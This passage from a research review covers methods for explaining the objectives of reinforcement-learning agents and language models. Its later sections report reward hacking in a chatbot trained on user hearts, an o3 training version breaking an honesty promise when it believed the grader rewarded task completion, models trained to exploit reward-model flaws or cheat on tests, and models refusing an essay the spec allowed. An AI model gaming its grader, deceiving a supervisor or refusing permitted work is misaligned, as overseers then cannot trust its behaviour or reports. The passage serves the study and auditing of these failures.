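MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure a term's influence by removing it from the total and checking how much the preferred action changes. In the lorry example, the agent would prefer overtaking by 7 to 6 without the collision term. It would still stay behind if either the fuel term or the distance term were removed, so only the collision term changes the decision. For a robot that can apply any force to its joints, the measure reduces to the term's weight multiplied by how steeply its estimate changes with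 the action.

MacGlashan and colleagues tracked each objective's influence while a simulated two-legged robot crossed an obstacle course. The reward for moving forward dominated for most of one run, but the penalty for falling took over twice, once when the robot nearly fell into a pit and again when it got stuck. They conclude that when the robot can't move forward, it will stand still rather than fall. A user could test this rule on a new obstacle, and couldn't have learned it from the two objectives' weights alone.

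A term's influence can also contradict its weight. When Juozapaitis and colleagues examined decisions near the landing pad in the landing game, the agent chose almost entirely on the basis of the small rewards for slowing down and getting closer, which the game's designers had added to help the agent learn. Someone reading the reward function would have expected the terms for a safe landing (100 points) and a crash (minus 100) to matter most.

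### Tests with people

Anderson and colleagues tested reward bars on 124 people with no background in AI. Participants watched the war-game agent make 14 decisions about which quadrant to attack, and predicted each choice beforehand. After each decision, one group saw six kinds of reward bar, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect an estimate. A third group saw both, and a control group saw only the agent's actions and their results.

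At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions. People who saw bars, with or without saliency maps, described the agent better than people who did not (p = .012). The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = .086). Only the group that saw both bars and saliency maps did significantly better than the control group (p = .005).

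The prediction results were less encouraging. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved during the session. At four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without any explanation. At three others, the control group did best and the group with both explanations did worst. Some participants with both explanations tried to take account of everything they had seen, while one person in the control group correctly assumed the agent would just attack the enemy with the lowest health.

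Bars could also omit information people needed. At the tenth decision, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and everyone who had seen only bars got it wrong. Anderson and colleagues think these people needed the saliency maps to see how much the agent's own health affected its estimates.

The agent also predicted heavy penalties for harming its allies, even when it was about to attack an enemy, although it never seemed to attack an ally if it had another option. It had learned with SARSA, and at least 10% of its choices during training were random. On a map with three allies and one enemy, a random attack hits an ally three times out of four, so the agent would hit an ally by accident on about 7.5% of turns. The random attacks stopped when training ended, but the agent's estimates still included the penalties for them.

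Only eight participants noticed this false expectation, and all eight had seen the bars. One wrote that the agent "appears to be afraid of what might happen". This is good evidence that bars can reveal errors that nobody finds by just watching the agent. But most of the roughly 60 people who saw the bars looked at the same error 14 times and didn't mention it.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked participants the easier question of which objectives each agent prioritized. In one study, 127 people judged driving agents that earned different rewards for speed, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. In the other, 159 people judged agents that played Pacman. In both studies, participants who saw still pictures with reward bars ranked the agents' priorities significantly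 better than those who watched short videos without bars, but the two groups differed little in confidence and satisfaction.

Some priorities were still hard to identify. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants could choose either reward or say that the agent was indifferent, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. With bars, 44% or 55% of answers about these two rewards were correct, depending on how the researchers had chosen the scenes, compared with 18% and 26% with videos alone.

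The bars would add little for the driving agents, because someone who has just set the weights on an interactive objective function already knows that an objective weighted 8 matters more than one weighted 5. They could add more in Pacman, where the original rewards were 1 for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and 20 to 160 for a ghost. An agent trained on these rewards concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many, though a user who read the rewards would probably have expected it to hunt ghosts. Septon and colleagues had to watch the agents' estimates and actions over several games before they could decide the right answers.

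These agents learned with HRA, which estimates each bar's value as if the agent would pursue one term alone. That may not matter much for ranking priorities, but it makes the bars' heights less reliable as forecasts.

### Adding what would have happened

Reward bars show how much reward the agent expects but not what it expects to happen. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) addresses this with a program called COViz. The program forces the agent to take its second-best action, lets it drive normally for the next seven steps, and shows the result beside what the agent actually did. In the lorry example, the user would see the car pull out and either pass safely or come close to another car.

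Two studies tested COViz on three driving agents with the same kinds of reward as before. Participants looked at four scenes for each agent and judged which of two rewards the agent prioritized. In the first study, 115 people each saw one kind of explanation. In the second, 49 people each saw three kinds, each with a different agent.

| What participants saw | Correct, study 1 | Correct, study 2 |
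|---|---|---|
| Scenes without an explanation | 31% | not tested |
| COViz videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Videos and bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination of videos and bars did significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies, while the difference between videos and bars was not significant. People in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice may have helped them, but this can't explain the almost identical result in the first study.

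Amitai and colleagues report that both single explanations beat guessing in these studies, but they don't state what guessing would score, so 45% is harder to judge. Guessing would score about 33% if participants could also answer that the agent had no preference, as in Septon and colleagues' studies. With only two possible answers, guessing would score 50%, and only the combination would have beaten it.

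People didn't like the combination that helped them most. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked it last and 28 ranked the videos first. One participant called the combination "too confusing for me". In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, seeing both explanations also added more time to each decision than the sum of what each added alone. A display that shows the bars first and plays the video on request might avoid some of this.

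In the experiments with reward bars described here, only Anderson and colleagues asked people to predict an agent's next action, and they found no general improvement. So the bars seem to help people say what an agent is pursuing, and sometimes what it has got wrong, more than they help people predict its choices.

### Removing behaviour and training again

Reward bars don't show where an agent's estimates came from. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests linking each bar to the training experiences that shaped it. A direct way to find these links is to remove some experiences, retrain the agent and see what changes.

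Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, show what agents with two objectives have learned about each one. They record an expert agent at a chosen pair of weights, cut the recordings into segments of 20 steps, and use a program to group similar segments. They then train one copy of the agent on all the segments and further copies that each lack one group. If a copy lacking one group is faster but wastes more energy than the copy trained on all the segments, the missing segments probably limited speed and saved energy.

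HalfCheetah, the simulated running animal, gave the clearest results when speed and energy saving had equal weights:

| Training data | Speed reward | Energy reward |
|---|---|---|
| All segments | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without group 0 (small, slow hops) | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without group 1 (long, fast strides) | 2,206 | 2,004 |
| Without group 2 (long, fast strides) | 1,273 | 2,360 |

Removing the slow hops raised the speed reward by 34% and lowered the energy reward by 15%. (The paper's discussion section mistakenly reports the reverse.) Removing group 2 had the opposite effect, as expected. Group 1 also consisted of long, fast strides, but removing it made the animal faster. The visual explanation fits only two of the three groups, which is weak support.

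Chance may be part of the reason. Rajapakse and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so nobody can tell how much the rewards would vary between two copies trained on the same segments. The copies also differ from the expert they are supposed to explain. For a simulated swimmer with most of the weight on saving energy, the expert's speed reward was 51 and the full copy's was 70. Removing one group lowered the copy's reward to 50, so the effect TREX measured was about as large as the copying error.

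The idea behind TREX has had mixed results elsewhere. In *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024) repeated an earlier study that removed groups of recordings from the training data of single-objective agents. The earlier study's main claim was that removing a group lowers the reward an agent expects at the start of a game. The claim held in a grid world and two video games, but not in a third game or in HalfCheetah. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had to write most of the code themselves and couldn't train for as long as they wanted, so their replication may have caused some of the failures.

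### Training again without an objective term

The same method can test a whole objective term by removing it, producing a new model, and listing the cases on which the old and new models disagree. This would answer the QUESTO participant who wanted to see how much each goal had contributed to a change in the model's output.

Removing a term that only selects among finished models requires no retraining. In the earlier pool of three forests, equal weights on Critical and test accuracy selected forest C. Without Critical, the selection would be forest B, the most accurate. On 123 test rows, C makes about 22 mistakes and B about 12, so they disagree on roughly 10 to 34 applicants. QUESTO already has both sets of predictions and could list those applicants immediately. The list would hold only for this pool, so the program should repeat the comparison with several new pools.

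Showing the effect of a term that changes training takes more work, because two runs with the same objective can give different models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) writes a model's output as an average over possible training runs plus noise from the particular run. This noise can easily hide a small effect. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that when one image was removed from a training set of 60,000, the effect on a prediction was usually too variable to distinguish from zero. Removing an objective term is a much bigger change, so its effects should often be easier to detect, but a single pair of runs still can't separate them from noise.

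*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recommends changing one thing, holding the rest of the training fixed, and reporting the differences between pairs of runs that share a random seed. For an objective term and an applicant x, the average effect over n seeds is:

effect(x) = (1/n) Σ [prediction with the term − prediction without it]

Suppose the loan officer wants to know what the Candidate marks do. A program trains ten forests with the marks and ten without. If nine of the first ten refuse an applicant and only three of the second ten do, the marks probably matter for that person, but if the counts are six and five, they probably don't. A gap of six or more would occur by chance about 1% of the time for an applicant on whom the forests split evenly, so the officer can expect one or two false alarms among 123 such applicants.

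The result shows what forests trained with the marks tend to do, but not why the particular forest on the officer's screen refused this applicant. *MAGIC* (2025) makes this distinction for training data and argues that people often want to know about the specific model they have. A program can get closer to explaining a specific model by repeating its original training run with the same random choices and only the term removed, though the answer may apply only to that run.

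Removing one term at a time can also mislead when terms overlap. If the objective includes both accuracy and F1, removing either may change nothing, because the other still rewards nearly the same models. The officer could wrongly conclude that neither matters. Removing both together avoids this, but with seven terms there are 21 pairs to test.

The computing time depends on the model. Ten seeds for each of seven terms, plus ten with the full objective, come to 80 runs, fewer than the 100 forests that QUESTO builds in every round. The simulated arm in MyoInteract has four reward terms and takes 20 to 60 minutes to train, so the same method would need 50 runs and take between 17 and 50 hours if they ran one after another. The user would learn very little from some of those runs, since an arm that gets no reward for reaching its targets may stay still to save effort.

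*BXRL* (2026) describes a comparison that takes less computation. It starts from the trained policy and looks for the smallest change that would raise or lower a chosen behaviour. For example, the smallest change that makes a driving agent collide less might be slowing down more often when the car ahead is close. However, several different changes may be equally small, and the program can find a different one depending on where it starts.

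### Looking inside the model

Reward bars, counterfactual videos and retraining don't explain the network's internal computation. The driving agent's bar shows an expected loss of 5 points from collisions, but not whether the network based this estimate on the gap in the traffic, the speed of the lorry or an irrelevant feature that happened to coincide with collisions in training.

Feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to an output. TalkToAgent does this with a method called DeepSHAP. Anderson and colleagues made saliency maps by altering parts of the game, for example by turning an enemy into a friend, and measuring how each reward bar changed. Linking the maps to the bars ties them to the objective, but it gives readers a lot to study, because six reward types and five properties of the game make 30 maps for a single action.

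People can easily misread attributions when they have no other information. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants had to identify which of four goals an agent was pursuing. When they used SARFA, an attribution method, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Retraining a model with a different seed can also change its attributions, as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes, so an attribution map from the original model may not apply to the retrained one.

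Mechanistic interpretability goes further and tries to work out the steps of the computation. A researcher might look for a pattern of activity inside the driving network that tracks the gap in the traffic, then alter the pattern while leaving the picture of the road unchanged. If the collision estimate changes as predicted, the network probably uses that pattern to estimate the risk. The researcher could then test how the pattern changes in fog, or when the vehicle ahead is a motorcycle, and predict a failure before it occurs. Tracing one estimate this way doesn't explain the whole network, and it takes far more expertise than reading a bar chart.

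## What stated objectives reveal about language models

The terms of a language model's objective can be as hard to interpret as the model itself. Helpfulness has no formula, so developers often train a second neural network, called a reward model, to score how helpful answers are, and then train the language model to earn high scores. Developers also write their goals in ordinary language that anyone can read, but these statements affect training only after a person or program interprets them.

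### How a stated goal reaches the model

Developers state their goals for language models in three main forms:

| Form | What a reader sees | How it affects the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted reward models | The name and weight of each term | The scores determine which answers training makes more likely |
| Scoring rubric | A list of criteria, often with points | A person or another model grades answers against the criteria, and the grades can serve as rewards |
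| Published specification or constitution | Principles, rules and examples | People or models use it when they write, choose or judge training examples |

Only the reward models enter training directly. Suppose a lender wants a language model to write to refused applicants, and its rubric gives one point each for stating the main reason, explaining how to appeal and staying under 200 words. A program can count the words, but a grader has to decide what qualifies as the main reason. If the grader accepts "your overall profile", the model will probably learn to write that, and the lender couldn't tell this from the rubric.

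A constitution is further removed from the finished model. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture on shaping models' personalities, describes the principles that Anthropic published for its model Claude in May 2023, which drew on sources as different as the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The program that generates training data samples from these principles, so the lecture calls the constitution a training input rather than a statement of final behaviour. It also quotes Anthropic's later account of character training, which relied on researchers closely checking how each trait changed the model. They would hardly need to do this if the text alone determined the model's behaviour.

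### What a weight on user approval changed

Eric Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, varied a single weight and tested the results on users of Meta's chatbot. Users can put a heart on an answer, but do so for only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million answers, a tenth of which had hearts, to predict the probability that an answer would get one. They used it alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety trained on expert annotators' judgements.

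During training, the language model wrote four answers to each prompt, and the program used the best-scoring one to update it. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. The three versions had the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3):

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
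| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Someone who saw only the objective's weights could have guessed that hearts would go up and that something else would get worse. Safety scores fell by a similar amount in both new versions. But that person would not have expected the goodbyes from the weights alone. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye repeatedly. People often use a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to include a heart. Both new versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

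The goodbyes probably added few hearts. Over a million answers, the aggressive version would include "bye" in about 20,800 more answers than the baseline and receive about 280 more hearts. If a goodbye raises the chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2%, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 21 of the 280. Most of the rest may have come from the more cheerful tone that the researchers noticed when they read the answers.

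More than half of the increase in goodbyes had already appeared at a weight of 0.1, where Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes and reported no visible problem. A user who moved this slider a little, read a few answers and found nothing odd would have wrongly thought the change was safe.

These weights also don't measure how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another in a single answer. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so it seems that no goodbye was scored for both charm and helpfulness. The researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness, much as Liu and colleagues rewarded short answers only if they were correct.

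The heart term was a reasonable measure. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to earn hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. It also correctly predicted that the new versions would get more hearts, but not how they would get them. The researchers found the change in tone with a sentiment classifier and by reading answers, and they warn that these methods miss finer changes. They add that interpreting the model was doubly difficult because users had defined what the signal rewarded.

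### When written principles conflict

CACTUS finds conflicts by comparing lists of marked rows, but a program can't do this with written principles, because two principles can be compatible in almost every conversation and clash in one. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used language models to write conversations in which a clash was likely.

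The researchers started with 3,307 values that earlier work had identified in Claude's conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a model wrote a user request that made it hard to serve both values, plus two versions in which the user clearly leaned towards one of them. In one example, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests.

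Twelve leading models of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, answered them. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and a model then placed all twelve answers on the scale. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the scores, taken for whichever value divides the models more:

D = max(SD of scores on value 1, SD of scores on value 2)

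The threshold for high disagreement was a standard deviation of 1.5, which is the result if six models score 1 on a value and the other six score 4. At least one pair of models differed significantly on over 220,000 of 300,000 varied requests, but twelve models make 66 pairs, so there were many chances for a pair to differ. Most of the models diverged on more than 70,000 requests.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement predicts breaches of OpenAI's Model Spec, a detailed public document on how its models should behave. Three judge models received the whole document and assessed whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. In the table, an answer is flagged if most judges labelled it non-compliant or ambiguous.

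| 1,000 requests drawn from | No model flagged | At least one flagged | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among the twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Disagreement among the OpenAI models predicts breaches. Some of the rise in the "at least one" column is expected, since five very different answers are more likely to include a bad one. The last column, which shows how often all five answers were flagged, is better evidence of a problem in the document, because varied answers should also be more likely to include an acceptable one. That share rose from 0.7% among requests with the least disagreement to 9.7% among those with the most.

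For high-disagreement requests, a warning that at least one of these models will probably break the specification would be right 82% of the time. A warning that no answer can satisfy the specification would usually be wrong, because at least one model gave an acceptable answer to about 90% of these requests.

A clash between values predicted breaches of the Spec much less well than disagreement between models did. Every request in the study set two values against each other, yet all five OpenAI models complied with the Spec on three-quarters of the random sample. The values came from Claude's conversations rather than from the Spec, so a stricter test would pair the Spec's own principles and predict the breaches before running any model. Researchers can measure disagreement only after several trained models have answered the request, so it is more like the after-training check that Das and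 Endert left out of CACTUS than the warnings they included.

A difficult request could also cause both disagreement and breaches without any contradiction in the text. Zhang and colleagues therefore read individual cases and found real contradictions in some. Under the Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions, but they should also restrict dangerous information. If a request could come from a legitimate researcher or from someone planning harm, helping may breach the restriction on dangerous information, while refusing may breach the principle of assuming good intentions.

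In other cases, it was unclear what a principle meant. When an answer explained loan underwriting with a simplified example, one judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, accepted it as educational, while another, o3, flagged it as financial advice without a disclaimer. Any breach rate for a document like this depends heavily on who judges the answers. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. If one objecting judge is enough to flag an answer, the share of requests with all five models flagged at the high end rises from 9.7% to 49.4%.

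Models can agree with each other and still violate OpenAI's Model Spec. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Spec includes the principle that no topic is off limits. A warning based on disagreement between models would have missed this violation. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every model declined to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. The judges rated all the answers compliant, so the Spec didn't determine how much help the user would get.

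When documents leave room for interpretation like this, models from the same company often favour the same values. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini models tended to favour emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok tended to favour efficiency. A user could probably predict the next answer better by comparing previous answers than by rereading the principles.

### What a model learns about its grader

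A model trained on a clear objective can still learn something its designers didn't intend, as when the CoinRun agent learned to move right. A language model can also learn about the grading itself, because its training data includes a great deal about how developers train models, and it can reason about what a grader will check.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. Reward-seeking means working out what would earn a high reward and acting on that. A model that decides not to cheat on a programming test because a grader would probably notice is reward-seeking without reward hacking. The Meta chatbot's goodbyes were reward hacking, but they could have arisen without any reasoning about hearts.

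A reward-seeking model and a model with the intended goal give the same answers whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguish the two by changing what the model believes about its grader. They train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, for example, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and in the other set the preferences are reversed. The grader's supposed preference affects what the copies do if each writes in the style its documents say the grader prefers, but not if both write the same code.

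The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but models sometimes recognize that as a test. In one transcript, a model decided the stated preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership instead.

They applied the method to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

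| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was far more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. After reading the documents about finishing tasks, it broke the promise 87% of the time, which is close to the rate before it had read any documents, so these hardly changed its behavior. Most of the difference came from the documents about honesty, after which it nearly always kept its promise. Both sets of documents made the earlier version more honest, perhaps because they all discussed honesty and promises.

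Coding style showed a similar trend. On average across 14 tests, the model's behaviour matched the grader's side of a conflict more often at later stages of training, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. Conflicts between two other parties, such as users and developers, changed its behaviour about as much as before. Højmark and colleagues also examined versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. The original model's behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, while that of a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

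Other models trained this way may not become reward-seekers. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment for a course, using Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo and o3 differ in too many ways for this to refute the original result, but users can't assume that a model seeks reward just because it learned from automatic grading.

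More varied training tasks may favor reward-seeking reasoning. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model earns 1,000 rewards during training. If these come from ten kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind gets about 100 of them, while the general strategy of working out what the grader will reward could get all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the narrow habit gets only ten. *Physics of RL* studies a mathematical toy model with this property. In this model, each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking reasoning means that training needs about ten times as much variety before that reasoning takes over. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which should let researchers test arguments like this one quantitatively.

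Placing the coin in different spots worked for CoinRun, but this kind of remedy could backfire if more varied training does favour reward-seeking. A reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader will reward will also earn full marks on the new tasks, so training on them would not push it to change.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that training could favour, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise. One possible safeguard is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that a shortcut that earns reward is acceptable. The model can then take the shortcut without disobeying its instructions, so it should be less likely to learn to ignore them.

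### Finding an objective nobody stated

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could discover a model's aim without being told it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*). They taught a model about supposed flaws in reward models and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model went on to exploit others that its training had never rewarded. Three of four teams worked out what it was doing. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers. An ordinary user has the same access as the fourth team, plus the stated objective, which in this case would have been misleading.

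Reading a model's written reasoning helps detect reward-seeking, but it can miss some cases. In tests designed to reveal this behavior, the two versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested mentioned the grader's preferences in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training one AI system on a large collection of experiments on another, so that people could ask the first system questions such as whether the second has an objective it wouldn't admit to. The first system would turn the question into something testable and produce data to answer it. This was still a research plan when Steinhardt published it in July 2026.

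### What a user could predict from the statement

A stated objective narrows down what to expect from a model. Raising the weight on hearts produced more hearts, and the Model Spec was clear enough for all five OpenAI models to comply with it on most of the random requests. A stated objective also suggests where to look for problems. Anyone who knew that Meta's chatbot was being trained to earn hearts could have asked when people give them, and might have thought of goodbyes before the model learned to use them.

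A reward-seeking model could be easier to predict from its objective than a model with sincere but unknown habits. A user who knew exactly what the grader rewarded could work out what the model would do, as in the airport example. But the user would also need to know what the model believes about the grader, since Højmark and colleagues changed the behaviour without changing any real grader. And the prediction would fail in a conversation where the model thought nobody was grading it.

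No study in this section let users change a language model's objective and then tested what they understood. Han and colleagues chose the weights themselves, and Zhang and colleagues used other models as judges. The three versions of Meta's chatbot would suit such a test. One group could see the weights, another could read a sample of each version's answers, and a third could do both. All three groups would then predict how the aggressive version responds to new messages, including a few lines of gibberish. People who had seen only the weights would probably expect cheerful replies rather than repeated goodbyes.
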